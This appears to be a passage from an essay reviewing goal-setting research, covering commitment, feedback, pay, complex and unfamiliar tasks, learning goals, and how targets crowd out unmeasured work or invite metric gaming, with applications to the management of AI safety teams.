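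People also differ in their attitudes to gains and losses. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) measured these attitudes before running experiments in which people worked or traded goods. The differences were substantial, and not everyone was loss averse. The treatments also had different effects on people with different attitudes.

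In the worked example, these differences would be enough to reverse the goal's effect. For someone who minds a unit below the goal as much as they enjoy a unit above it, the goal leaves output at 10. If the penalty for a unit below the goal is only 0.5, a goal of 15 makes the person stop at 5, half of what they would produce without a goal. A manager who sets the same target for a whole team could therefore raise some people's output and lower others', and a positive average effect would hide this.

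Goals can still act as reference points. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Higgins, Kanze and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the research on loss aversion and concluded that reference points make people more sensitive to outcomes, sometimes to positive ones and sometimes to negative ones. It added that people may use several reference points at once. A worker might compare today's output with the target, yesterday's output and a colleague's, but the example allows for only one.

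People usually have more than one goal. In *Multiple Goals as Reference Points*, four studies of academic and fitness goals showed that reaching one goal while missing the other felt worse than the sum of the two separate feelings. Missing one goal took away some of the pleasure of reaching the other. If the worked example had two tasks, the person's effort on each would depend on how the other was going, so calculating them separately would give the wrong answer.

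The example also assumes that the person keeps the goal. A goal affects output only while the person minds missing it. Someone with a goal of 30 ends up at -40, while someone with no goal ends up at 5, so the first person could decide that 30 was never realistic, go back to 10 units and feel much better.

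## What a goal needs in order to work

Someone who gives up on a goal because falling short feels bad is no longer committed to it, and a goal without commitment probably does very little. Researchers think goals need other conditions too. Locke and colleagues wrote in 1980 that people must have enough ability, see how they are progressing, and accept the goal if someone else assigned it, and that money for reaching the goal and a supportive manager also help. Later accounts of the theory add adequate resources and goals that do not conflict. The evidence for some of these conditions is much better than for others.

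### Commitment

Commitment should matter more for hard goals than for easy ones. People who barely care about an easy goal will often reach it anyway, but a hard one takes some determination.

*Goal commitment and the goal-setting process* (Klein, Wesson and colleagues, 1999) pooled 83 independent samples to study the causes and effects of goal commitment. The analysis showed that commitment is critical to high performance, especially when goals are difficult, according to *Goal Commitment*, part of a handbook on performance management. People also tend to be more committed to a goal if they find it important or attractive and think they have the skills to reach it, according to *Rapid evidence assessment of the research literature* (Barends, Janssen and Velghe, 2016), a review for the CIPD, a professional body for human resources staff.

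Nearly all researchers considered commitment vital, but Donovan and Radosevich (1998), in *The moderating role of goal commitment on the goal difficulty performance relationship*, pointed out that few had tested whether it changes the effect of a goal. Those who had tested it had reached different conclusions, and Donovan and Radosevich's own meta-analysis did not support giving commitment a central role. In *A test of goal commitment as a moderator of the relationship*, students set their own goals for three exams. The level of the goal predicted performance on all three, but commitment did not improve the prediction, either by itself or in combination with the level.

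The exam study is weaker evidence than it looks. Students who choose their own exam goals probably nearly all mean to reach them, and a study can't detect the effect of commitment if commitment hardly varies. The less determined students may also have set lower goals, in which case the goal level already reflected some of their commitment. Assigning students hard goals would be a better test.

Attempts to strengthen commitment have had disappointing results. In *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, Epton and colleagues found 27 tests that combined a goal with a commitment technique, such as asking people to affirm that they would do it. These people did better than people with neither (d = 0.20), but the effect was smaller than the 0.34 for goals alone. In another 21 tests, people had a goal and a written contract with a witness, and the effect was 0.11, not significantly different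 from zero.

But Epton and colleagues had only one test of a commitment technique with a difficult goal, so the 0.20 is almost no evidence about difficult goals, where the theory expects commitment to matter most. Asking people to affirm that they will do something easy may be pointless. The 0.20 and the 0.34 also come from different studies. The review includes field studies of commitment to riding the bus, for example, and a travel habit may be harder to change than a score on a laboratory task.

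Goal setting had a smaller effect, by 0.19, in studies that asked people how committed they were. Epton and colleagues suggest that the question may have made some people realize they were not committed.

### Public goals and other people watching

Locke and Latham argue that announcing a goal strengthens commitment, because giving it up then looks like a lack of integrity to others and to oneself. In 1989 Hollenbeck, Williams and Klein found that college students were more committed to difficult grade goals when the goals were public than when they were private.

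The randomized trials that Epton and colleagues pooled fit this claim. The effect of goals was larger by 0.41 when people set them publicly, as they did in 58 of the 255 comparisons with enough information to tell. Group goals had a similar advantage over other goals (0.48). These two results probably overlap, because everyone in a group usually knows its goal. Epton and colleagues tested each feature separately, so some of the apparent benefit of publicity may come from working in a group, or vice versa.

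The effect of goals was larger still, by 0.60, in 22 comparisons where someone monitored people's behavior without telling them how they were doing. Both groups were observed, so observation alone cannot explain why the group with the goal did better. A plausible explanation is that people care more about an observer who can see whether they have succeeded. Someone who is only trying to do their best can always claim to have done so.

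Research also suggests that people work harder when someone else may judge the result. According to Barends and colleagues, Harkins and Lowe found in 2000 that goals had more effect when the experimenter set them than when people set their own, and that the prospect of being judged by the experimenter motivated people more than the chance to judge themselves.

### Assigned goals and the Latham–Erez experiments

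Latham's research suggested that letting people help set a goal, which might be expected to help them accept it, made little difference to performance. *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance*, by Latham, Steele and Saari, compared people who helped set their goals with people who were assigned them. When the goals were equally difficult, both groups performed equally well. People assigned hard goals, taken from the top quarter of those that others had helped set, outperformed people who chose lower goals themselves. By this account, participation helps only if it leads people to choose higher goals, as it did for the scientists at Weyerhaeuser.

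Miriam Erez, a psychologist working in Israel, had found the opposite. In her experiments, people who discussed a goal in a group accepted it more readily and performed better than people who were assigned one.

In 1988 Latham, Erez and Locke published an unusual attempt to settle the matter. Latham and Erez reviewed each other's studies and looked for any difference that might explain the results, with Locke as mediator. Christopher Castille describes the process in SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. They came up with five possible explanations:

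- Latham's tasks may have seemed more important to the people doing them.
- Erez's participants discussed goals in groups of five or six, while Latham's talked to one supervisor or experimenter.
- Half of Erez's participants had set a goal of their own before they received a new one, and they may have resented the change.
- Israel was a more collectivist society than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked.
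- The two researchers gave different instructions to people with assigned goals.

Latham and Erez discovered the difference in their instructions only by talking to each other, because their published papers had not fully described it. Latham thanked participants, told them what the company wanted from the work, and called the goal "difficult but attainable". Erez told her participants what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

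Each of them then designed two experiments, and research assistants ran all four. The main reason for the dispute was the instructions. People given a goal with a friendly explanation, which the researchers called "tell and sell", did as well as people who had helped to set their goal. People given only the number did worse. Latham, Erez and Locke list four other procedural differences that contributed, including how hard the goals were and whether the experimenter told people to reject goals they disliked. According to Castille, these affected commitment but not performance.

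The experiments took place at two American universities, so they could not directly compare Israelis with Americans, although participants' values seemed to make little difference. Latham and Erez still disagreed on some points, but later evidence is broadly consistent with their result. Epton and colleagues found no difference in effect between goals that people set themselves, goals that someone assigned, and goals agreed on jointly.

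### Feedback

Feedback lets people see how far they are from a goal and whether they need to work harder or try something else. Becker tested this in 1978 by asking 80 families to use less electricity over several weeks in the summer. Half had a goal of cutting their use by 20% and half by 2%, and half of each group learned three times a week how much they were using. Only the families with both the 20% goal and the feedback used significantly less than a control group, saving about 13% to 15%.

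In 1983 Bandura and Cervone found something similar with students doing strenuous exercise. Students who had both a goal and information about their performance put in much more effort, but those who had only one of the two did not.

Two earlier meta-analyses, by Tubbs in 1986 and Neubert in 1998, pooled experiments that compared people who had a goal and feedback with people who had only a goal. Adding feedback had effects of 0.56 and 0.63, larger than the average effect of having a goal.

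Across 25 tests, Epton and colleagues found that people who had both a goal and feedback did no better than people who had neither (d = 0.01, with a confidence interval from -0.27 to 0.29). This is strange, because even if feedback added nothing, people with both should still have benefited from the goal by about 0.34. Feedback could have canceled out the goal's effect, but it seems more likely that these tests differed from the others in some other way. They were also small, with about 43 participants per test (1,071 in total), and Epton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few people.

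The review's comparison groups had no goal, so it also excluded comparisons of goals with and without feedback, which are the most direct test of whether feedback helps.

The review's main analysis raises a more serious problem for the theory. In 154 of the 384 comparisons, both the goal group and the control group received feedback, and goals had no greater effect in these than in the rest. One possible reason is that many tasks give people feedback anyway. Someone doing arithmetic problems can count how many they have finished, but a family can't easily see how much electricity it has used.

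Feedback probably helps when people can't otherwise see their progress. However, the effects of 0.56 and 0.63 may be overestimates, because the earlier meta-analyses drew mainly on published studies.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Harkin and colleagues, cited by Barends and colleagues, found that monitoring their own progress also helps people reach their goals. It helped more when people reported the results or made them public, and when they physically recorded them.

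Feedback may also work differently depending on commitment. In 2003 Renn studied rehabilitation counselors at a state agency. *Goal Commitment* reports that more feedback went with better performance among highly committed counselors and worse performance among less committed ones. People who don't care much about a goal may take bad news about it as a reason to drop it. Or supervisors may have given more feedback to uncommitted counselors because they were already doing badly.

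### Ability and resources

A committed person with good feedback can still fail if the goal is too hard. Epton and colleagues found only 10 cases in which the goal was so hard that success was improbable, too few to analyze. They cite exercise studies suggesting that such goals may still motivate people but reduce what they achieve.

A single target for everyone will also be too easy for some people. In a 2015 laboratory experiment by Corgnet, Gómez-Miñambres and Hernán-González, low-ability workers performed 40% better with goals than in the baseline condition, while high-ability workers performed the same either way. Barends and colleagues note that the goals were probably challenging only for the low-ability workers. An earlier randomized study by Jeffrey and colleagues found that goals matched to ability improved performance more than a single target for everyone.

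Epton and colleagues found no eligible trial in which experimenters deliberately varied resources or constraints, and most studies described the working conditions too briefly to compare them. The case that goals need adequate resources therefore rests more on common sense. A logging crew can't fill trucks that have broken down, and an AI safety team can't reach an exact target for experiments without the computing time to run them.

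### Pay

Researchers reported larger gains in field experiments on goals when employers added incentives, but Locke and Latham warn that paying people only if they reach a very difficult goal can lower their performance.

Suppose a factory sets a goal of 100 parts an hour, which one worker in ten can reach. It could pay a $20 bonus for reaching 100 and nothing otherwise, or it could pay 20 cents a part. After half an hour, one worker has made 35 parts and is on course for 70. At 20 cents a part, the worker will earn $14 for the hour, and each extra part adds 20 cents. With the bonus, the worker earns nothing for either 35 or 70 parts, and so has no financial reason to continue after realizing that 100 is out of reach.

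Locke and Latham say that people in this position lose confidence, lower their personal goals, and then perform worse. With a goal of 75, this worker would still have a chance at the bonus and a good reason to speed up.

In a 1981 laboratory experiment, Mowen, Middlemist and Luther varied how hard the goal was and how people were paid. People performed best with hard goals when they were paid piece rates, but with moderate goals when they were paid a bonus for reaching the goal.

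The experiment by Corgnet and colleagues also used piece rates, and workers' pay did not depend on whether they reached their goals. Goals helped most when the piece rate was high. Pay and hard goals can therefore work well together as long as people earn something for partial progress.

### Conflicting goals

A group with a clear goal can still do badly because its members have other goals. When people depend on each other's work, someone trying to get the highest personal score may have reason to withhold information or leave a colleague's problem unsolved. This is probably why the studies pooled in *The effect of goal setting on group performance* found that groups did poorly when each member aimed to maximize their own performance.

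In 1995 Crown and Rosse found that groups did worse when members had goals for their own scores, and better when each member's goal was to contribute as much as possible to the group.

In 2000, Seijts and Latham studied conflict between personal and group goals using a social dilemma, in which each person can make more money by not cooperating, but everyone does better if they all cooperate. Groups performed worse when members had a personal goal of making money for themselves, even if the group also had a goal. Personal goals that were compatible with the group's goal improved its performance.

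An exact personal goal could damage a shared goal more than a vague one would, because it directs people's attention so effectively. If a company's shared goal is safety but its teams have product launch dates to meet, the teams may put the dates first. The experiments were short, though, and colleagues who expect to work together for years may have more reason to cooperate than people who meet once in a laboratory.

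## Complex and unfamiliar work, where "do your best" can win

People who don't yet know how to do a piece of work can do worse with a target than without one, even if they are committed to the goal, get regular feedback and have every resource they need.

A 1987 meta-analysis by Wood, Mento and Locke sorted goal-setting studies by how complex the task was. On the simplest tasks, people with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.77 standard deviations, which means the average person with a goal did better than about 78% of the do-your-best group. On the most complex tasks, the advantage fell to 0.41 standard deviations, and the average person with a goal did better than about 66% of the do-your-best group. That average still favors goals, but "do your best" could still have won in individual experiments.

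This section uses Wood's definition of complexity, as does *Goal setting in teams* (Nahrgang, DeRue and colleagues, 2013). It has three parts: how many separate pieces of information a person has to handle, how carefully they have to order and combine their actions, and how much the link between actions and results changes along the way. Addition problems score low on all three, and directing planes into an airport scores high. The definition depends only on the task, so directing planes is equally complex for a beginner and a controller with ten years' experience.

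### Landing planes with a target score

Kanfer and Ackerman (1988; journal version 1989), in *Ability/Motivation Interactions in Complex Skill Acquisition*, describe three experiments in which 1,010 US Air Force trainees played a computer game that imitated air traffic control. A new plane joined the queue every seven seconds. Trainees used the keyboard to bring it into a holding pattern, move it down through three levels and land it before its fuel ran out. Under the hardest of the six rules, the choice of runway depended on the type of plane, the wind, and whether the ground was dry, wet or icy. The weather changed about twice a minute. Trainees earned 50 points for a landing and lost 10 for breaking a rule and 100 for a crash.

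In the first experiment, everyone played one ten-minute round with the instruction to do their best. For the next three rounds, 149 trainees had a goal of 1,900 points a round, which only about one in ten players had reached in a pilot, while the other 167 kept the instruction to do their best. The goal made no significant difference to landings or errors in those rounds or the six that followed.

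In the second experiment, 142 other trainees played four rounds before they got a goal, this time of 2,200 points. They improved more over the remaining rounds than the do-your-best group had, but that group came from the first experiment, so the comparison was not randomized. However, *Stage of task learning as a moderator of the goal-performance relationship* (1989) similarly reports that specific, difficult goals beat do-your-best goals when people received them in the middle stages of learning.

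The third experiment, with 552 trainees, is the most informative. Each trainee first spent about 40 minutes on one part of the game. Half studied the rules by answering questions about whether a move was legal. The other half practiced keystrokes, typing sequences shown on the screen without having to work out why. Half of each group then got a goal of 2,200 points for the first three of six rounds of the full game. Trainees with the goal did better than those doing their best if they had studied the rules, but worse if they had practiced keystrokes. Both effects were larger for trainees with lower scores on the military's aptitude tests.

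The goal was extremely hard for beginners. Reaching 2,200 points takes at least 44 landings without a mistake, and trainees with no goal averaged 12 landings in their first full round. An easier goal might have hurt performance less. But both training groups had the same goal and were about equally confident of reaching it, so its difficulty can't explain why it helped one group and hurt the other.

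The rules training that reversed the effect also seems modest. When trainees wrote down the rules at the end of the session, those who had studied them scored 5.7 points out of 14, and the others scored 4.8. The gap was probably wider before both groups had played for an hour.

### Where the attention goes

Kanfer and Ackerman explain their results by treating attention as a limited supply that people divide among the task, keeping track of their own progress, and thoughts about other things. A target leads people to check their score, compare it with the goal and worry about the gap. Beginners have no attention to spare, so this takes attention away from the planes. After some practice the rules take less thought, and the extra effort that a goal brings out can go into the game.

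Some support comes from a 1985 experiment by Frederick Kanfer and Stevenson, in which people memorized pairs of items. Those who were regularly asked how they were doing learned less than those who weren't asked, and about as little as people who solved arithmetic problems instead of answering questions, so thinking about one's own performance seems to act as a second task.

In the air traffic game, trainees with a goal remembered about half a rule less than those without one, which also fits. Trainees who had practiced keystrokes and then got a goal reported paying less attention to the game and having more negative thoughts about how they were doing. These reports are weaker evidence because the trainees filled in the questionnaire after doing badly, which may have caused the thoughts.

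The first experiment was a poor test of the explanation. Trainees had 27 chances to check their progress towards the goal and used fewer than five on average. Kanfer and Ackerman suspect that the early goal had no overall effect because it rarely prompted trainees to check their progress.

### Switching methods too often

A target may also lead beginners to search badly for strategies. In *Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance*, Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989) had students predict companies' stock prices from three cues about each company. Students with specific, difficult goals searched more actively for strategies, but their predictions were less accurate. In the first experiment, 34 students made predictions for 100 companies, either doing their best or trying to come within $10 of the actual price. In the second, 88 students were told to do their best, to come within $30,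 $20 or $10, or to start at $30 and tighten the goal by $5 after every 20 predictions. The third repeated the first with 30 students and a different formula behind the prices.

Suppose a student has a fairly good rule for combining the three cues and misses a price by $12. Someone doing their best might be happy with that, but someone with a goal of getting within $10 has failed and has a reason to try another rule. A student who keeps changing rules never makes enough predictions with any one to find out whether it works. The groups were small, with fewer than 20 students each, although the result held up under a second price formula.

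Seijts and Latham (2005), in *Learning versus performance goals*, describe the same behavior as a scramble. Their example is a novice golfer who badly wants a certain score and starts switching irons, hoping something will help.

They contrast this with truck drivers at Weyerhaeuser who had a goal for daily trips. The drivers began coordinating by radio so that a truck was there whenever there was timber to load. They already knew how to use a radio and how the site worked, and the goal gave them a reason to combine that knowledge. The students predicting stock prices had no such knowledge.

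### Goals for learning

Latham and his colleagues accept that a difficult target score can hurt beginners' performance, but they attribute this to the kind of goal. They argue that a specific, difficult goal still helps people who don't know how to do a task, as long as the goal is to find ways of doing it.

Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, tested this by having 114 business students draw up schedules. On a simple version of the task, students with a performance goal produced more correct schedules than students told to do their best. On a complex version, students with a learning goal did better than both of those groups and used more strategies that worked. In Seijts and Latham's *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals* (2001), 96 people had to learn how to schedule classes. Those told to do their best did better than those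 with a specific, difficult performance goal, and those with a specific, difficult learning goal did better still.

The most detailed test is in *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004). In it, 170 business students each ran a simulated cell phone company for 13 simulated years, making decisions about prices, advertising, finance and so on. For the first eight years, five strategies worked well, such as buying licenses in every available market and concentrating on business customers. Then the government deregulated the industry, those strategies lost much of their value, and the students had to find new ones. Some students had a goal of raising their market share from 7% to 21%, some had a goal of identifying and implementing at least six strategies, and the rest were told to do their best.

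| Goal | Average market share | Market share in the final year | Students who reached 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six strategies | 9.27% | 11.12% | 8 of 50 |
| Do your best | 6.72% | 7.50% | 6 of 59 |
| 21% of the market | 6.25% | 6.44% | 1 of 61 |

Only one of the 61 students aiming for a 21% market share reached it, compared with 14 of the 109 students with other goals. The small difference in market share between the 21% group and the do-your-best group was not statistically significant. Students with the learning goal asked for more information about the industry and its customers, and spent about 102 minutes on the simulation, compared with 91 for those with the market share goal.

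Seijts and Latham later wrote that the learning goal produced almost twice the market share that the performance goal did. The table shows a smaller advantage, about 50% on average and about 70% in the final year.

It is also unclear which part of the learning goal helped. Only that group's instructions said that thinking about strategies leads to higher performance. When Seijts and colleagues asked students how specific their goals were, the learning goal scored 3.37 out of 5 and "do your best" scored 3.36. They suggest that the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough, or that people think of specificity as a feature of end results. Another possibility is that the advice to think about strategies produced most of the benefit and the number six added little. A fourth group, told to do their best to find good strategies, would have tested this.

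### Goals along the way

Another remedy is to keep the performance goal but add proximal goals on the way to it. Someone with only a final target may not discover until late in the task that their method isn't working, whereas someone who misses an early goal can find out while there is still time to change methods.

Latham and Seijts (1999), in *The effects of proximal and distal goals on performance*, paid 39 young adults by the piece to make toys. According to Locke and Latham's 2002 summary of goal-setting theory, people told to do their best outperformed people with only a distal goal, and people with both distal and proximal goals performed best.

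That result came from groups of about 13 people, so it needed repeating. In the class-scheduling experiment two years later, *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals*, adding proximal goals to either kind of distal goal did not improve performance, although people with a learning goal and proximal goals used the most strategies. But in a team experiment, *The effects of proximal and distal goals on strategy development*, teams with both proximal and distal goals put more work into their strategies, set themselves harder goals and outperformed teams with only a distal goal.

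Proximal goals may therefore help on unfamiliar work, though the evidence is mixed. They could also backfire in a task like stock prediction, where students reacted too quickly to each miss.

### Learning goals in teams

Nahrgang and colleagues tested whether specific learning goals work for teams as well as they had for individuals. They put 320 students into 80 teams of four to defend a region in a military simulation. Each member guarded a quarter of the region and had to tell enemy forces from friendly ones. Members could share what they learned about a force and attack enemies in a teammate's quarter.

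After 90 minutes of training, each team got one of three goals. Some were told to do their best to learn the task. Some were told to learn six specific things about it, including how to tell enemy forces apart and how to trade speed against accuracy. The others got target scores that roughly the top quarter of earlier teams had reached. Some teams in each condition played a harder version, with more forces, an uneven workload and kinds of enemy they had not seen in training.

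The teams with six specific things to learn did worst, and the gap was widest on the harder version. There they also coordinated less, sharing less information and helping less in each other's quarters. Nahrgang and colleagues argue that when everyone concentrates on the same short list, people are less likely to notice or pass on anything else. In earlier work with individuals, people with specific learning goals also learned less of the material that the goals left out.

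This is awkward for the theory's reply, since teams do much difficult work. But the two studies used different kinds of learning goal. Seijts and colleagues asked students to find a set number of strategies and let them look anywhere. Nahrgang and colleagues gave teams a list of topics instead, because students in the earlier experiment hadn't seen the numerical goal as specific. A list directs people to particular topics, so it could narrow their search more than a number does.

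The experiment also can't show whether a target score works better than "do your best", because no team was simply told to do its best on the score. The teams with target scores did well even on the harder version, perhaps because they had trained for an hour and a half and were past the stage when targets hurt performance.

van Mierlo and Kleingeld (2010), in *Goals, Strategies, and Group Performance*, did include groups with a nonspecific goal in two experiments on building towers. Those groups cooperated and performed well, which the researchers had not expected. Their explanation is that the task needed both speed and accuracy under time pressure, and that a specific, difficult goal for quantity may lead a group to take risks that make it less likely to reach the goal.

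### An experiment on creative ideas

Many workplaces teach staff to set SMART goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and timed. *SMART goals are no more effective for creative performance than do-your-best goals* (Pietsch, Riddell and colleagues, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment that compared these with "do your best" goals and with "open" goals, which are non-specific and invite people to explore. Before and after getting one of the three kinds of goal, the 247 participants did the Alternate Use Task, a common creativity test that asks people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects.

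The three groups did not differ meaningfully in creative performance, but an experiment can easily miss a modest difference. Pietsch and colleagues compared do-your-best and open goals with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The test did not show equivalence, so a difference between the two remains possible.

With about 82 people per group, comparing only final scores would have had roughly a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.34, the average in the randomized trials that Epton and colleagues pooled. Measuring everyone beforehand should have raised that chance somewhat.

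A SMART goal is also supposed to be achievable and realistic, so even on Locke's account it may be too easy to produce better results than "do your best". The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the popular SMART formula than against his theory, but it also shows that a goal can be specific without improving performance.

### Why the pooled results show no effect of complexity

Two of the larger meta-analyses found no sign that task complexity matters. *The effect of goal setting on group performance*, by Kleingeld and colleagues, found that complexity did not significantly change the effect of group goals. Epton, Currie and Armitage found no difference by complexity in the randomized trials they analyzed.

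One likely reason is that these analyses compare tasks, while the experiments suggest that a goal's effect depends on how well people know the task. In Kanfer and Ackerman's third experiment, the game was equally complex for everyone, but the goal helped trainees who had studied the rules and hurt those who hadn't. A meta-analysis that codes each task as simple or complex would put both results in the complex category, where they would partly cancel out.

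Coding complexity is also imprecise, since someone has to judge it from a few sentences in a methods section. Few experiments use unfamiliar tasks, and many of the experiments that Epton and colleagues pooled involved things people already knew how to do, if not well. Kleingeld and colleagues had only 49 effect sizes for group goals, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

The gap between 0.77 and 0.41 in the 1987 result may also partly reflect other differences between the studies of simple tasks and the studies of complex ones. Experiments that vary the task or the training directly are better evidence, because the people and the setting stay the same. Winters and Latham found that a performance goal beat "do your best" on simple schedules but not on complex ones, and Kanfer and Ackerman found that a goal's effect depended on training. So it seems fairly safe to say that difficult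 targets can hurt people who are still learning a task, but much less safe to predict a goal's effect from the complexity of the task alone.

### Routine and exploratory safety work

Some AI safety work is routine, such as running a known test on a model before release. The staff have run the test before, the steps are written down, and anyone with access can check whether it was done. Publishing a report on each significant new model, as companies promised the White House, is similar once a company has done it a few times. This work is more like loading trucks than like the first day of the air traffic game, so the usual finding should apply. People told to test as much as they can will probably test less than people given a specific, difficult number of tests to complete.

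Open research problems, such as establishing that a capable model has no hidden aims, are different. Nobody has a reliable way to do this, so researchers with a goal of solving it by a certain date cannot succeed by working harder at a familiar procedure. They may drop a promising method at the first disappointing result, as the stock-prediction students did. A target may also lead them to work on whichever part of the problem they already know how to do.

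Most projects mix exploratory work, such as designing a new test, with routine work, such as running that test on the next ten models. Even highly speculative research includes chores such as cleaning data and repeating an experiment with different settings. Hiring people and setting aside computing time are also routine, since neither requires a discovery. A company could set a specific goal for how much computing time safety researchers get without telling them what to find.

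Experience also affects whether specific goals help. The engineers and scientists at Weyerhaeuser did complex work and still improved with specific goals, but those goals were for useful behaviors, not discoveries. Experienced safety researchers are skilled at parts of their work, such as writing code and running experiments, but are still beginners at the problem itself. None of the experiments put people in that position for more than a few hours, so they can't show whether a target that hurts performance at first would help over several years.

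People in the do-your-best groups knew what they were supposed to do their best at, so these results don't support an open-ended pledge, even one about exploratory work. Seijts and colleagues asked theirs to gain as much market share as possible by the end of the simulation, and showed them their market share after every round. The air traffic trainees could watch their scores change on the screen. A promise to advance AI safety gives a research team much less guidance.

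## How targets crowd out unmeasured work and invite gaming

A specific goal directs people towards some work and therefore away from the rest. In Locke and Bryan's experiment, drivers could see how they were doing on other aspects of their driving but improved only on those for which they had goals, so information alone didn't draw their effort to the others.

Staw and Boettger showed in 1990 that a specific goal can make people's work worse overall. *Goals Gone Wild*, by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, describes the experiment. Students corrected a paragraph, supposedly for a brochure promoting the business college, that contained both grammatical errors and blatant errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students told specifically to correct either the grammar or the content.

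Inexperience might explain the air traffic trainees' result, but it can't explain this one, because students know how to proofread. Students told to do their best had to decide for themselves what a good brochure needed, so they fixed faults that nobody had mentioned. An experimenter who counted only grammatical corrections could have missed the problem.

The students with a grammar goal may have seen the content errors and left them for someone else, or they may never have noticed them. Ordóñez and colleagues compare the effect of narrow goals to a well-known attention experiment, in which many people counting basketball passes failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. If the students missed the content errors in the same way, they may have been willing to fix them.

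Setting a goal for the neglected part as well does not always solve the problem. In a 1992 study of stock selection by Gilliland and Landis, participants with goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality to reach the quantity goal when both goals were difficult. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people give more attention to whichever goal is easier to reach and measure.

### When extra effort makes up for the neglect

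Suppose a safety researcher divides 10 hours a week between running standard tests on AI models, which the company counts, and looking into odd behavior that the tests don't cover, which nobody counts. Suppose also that *a* hours of testing and *b* hours of looking into odd behavior have a total value of √a + √b. Each extra hour on either is then worth a little less than the one before, and the best split is five hours on each.

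| Situation | Hours on counted work | Hours on uncounted work | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Target, same total hours | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Target, 14 hours in total | 8 | 6 | 5.28 |
| Target, 14 hours, all on counted work | 14 | 0 | 3.74 |

Now the company sets a testing target that takes 8 hours to reach. If the researcher still works 10 hours, the total value falls from 4.47 to 4.24. The company will see more testing and may well conclude that the target worked.

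If the target also makes the researcher work 14 hours, 6 hours are left for the odd behavior and the value rises to 5.28. About 10.7 hours of work would be enough to match the original value, provided that all the time beyond the 8 hours of testing went to the uncounted work.

In the last row, a researcher who spends all 14 hours on testing produces less value than one who splits 10 hours evenly, and would have to work 20 hours to catch up. So whether a target helps or harms depends on how much extra effort it brings and where that effort goes.

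Difficult goals raise effort in experiments, so a target can realistically increase total effort. But participants in a half-hour experiment can usually work harder. People who already work long hours have less room to do so, and a target is more likely to shift their effort between tasks than to increase it.

### Why an employer might prefer a fixed wage

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a general version of this problem for pay in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The employer can't see the effort, only measures of the results, which may be noisy or missing. The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result, and the worker weighs the expected pay against the effort and the risk that a noisy measure will lower the pay.

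In the main version, the cost of effort depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. With two tasks, and leaving out risk, the worker chooses efforts t₁ and t₂ to maximize α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂), where α₁ and α₂ are the pay rates and C is the cost of effort. If the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero. Moving an hour from the second task to the first is then no more tiring and earns the worker α₁, so the worker drops the second task altogether, as in the last row of the table.

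A fixed wage pays nothing extra for either task, so the worker has no financial reason to favor one. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without incentives, because they don't mind working up to a point. The employer can ask them to divide that work sensibly. If the measured task is worthless without the unmeasured one, the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good, objective measure of the first task. More generally, the harder it is to measure the tasks that compete for a worker's time, the weaker the case for rewarding the ones that are easy to measure.

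Their main illustration is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity and improving students' speaking and writing. Similarly, a factory worker paid for each part may take poor care of the machine.

One solution in the model is to split the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The first person can then have strong incentives because they have no hard-to-measure work to neglect. This only works if the tasks can be separated, and a company can't easily make one person responsible for producing a part and another for its quality.

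The model is about money, whereas the proofreading students apparently changed what they did because of an instruction. The model also assumes that workers don't care about the unpaid task, but most teachers presumably do, so the neglect is likely to be partial. Still, the fixed wage has much in common with "do your best". Under both, some easily counted output is lost, but people are free to look after the rest of the work.

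### How far the benefit of a goal spreads

The randomized trials pooled in *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* give some idea of how much a goal helps with things other than the one it names. Epton and colleagues sorted the outcomes by how closely they matched the goal. The effect was 0.37 when the two matched directly, as when people aimed to lose weight and the trial measured weight lost. It was 0.18 when they were indirectly related, as when people aimed to resist food and the trial measured weight lost. It was 0.10 when they were only marginally related, but that figure comes from five tests and its confidence interval runs from -0.21 to 0.40, so the true effect could easily be zero.

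The benefit is therefore about half as large for an outcome one step removed from the goal. Some of that drop isn't due to neglect. Weight also depends on exercise, illness and other things, so a goal about resisting food would affect weight less than it affects eating, even if people kept to the goal perfectly.

The indirect outcomes were mostly things the goal was supposed to promote, not rival tasks that competed for the same hours, so the 0.18 effect on them also doesn't prove that a goal for one task helps unmeasured work. The average effect of 0.34 mostly describes how well people did at what they were aiming for, because roughly three quarters of the outcomes matched the goal directly.

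### Neglect, metric gaming and false reporting

A target can mislead in three ways, each of which requires different evidence. In neglect, people do more of the measured work and less of something else. The number is accurate and the improvement is real, but the number doesn't include what was lost elsewhere. In metric gaming, people improve the number without improving what it was meant to measure. In false reporting, someone has altered or invented the number.

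A hospital with a target of admitting emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours might move nurses to the emergency department from other wards, which would then be neglected. It might instead game the metric by leaving patients on wheeled stretchers in a hallway and classifying the stretchers as beds. Inspectors in England did find hospitals doing something like this. A clerk might also record the wrong admission time.

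Researchers don't all use the words this way. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, count lower performance on untargeted work as a type of gaming and discuss false reports under the same heading.

They also explain why outsiders have trouble drawing the distinction. Figures showing that an organization met its targets look the same whether all is well or the organization neglected unmeasured work, met the number while defeating the target's purpose, or missed the target and hid the fact.

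### The English hospital targets

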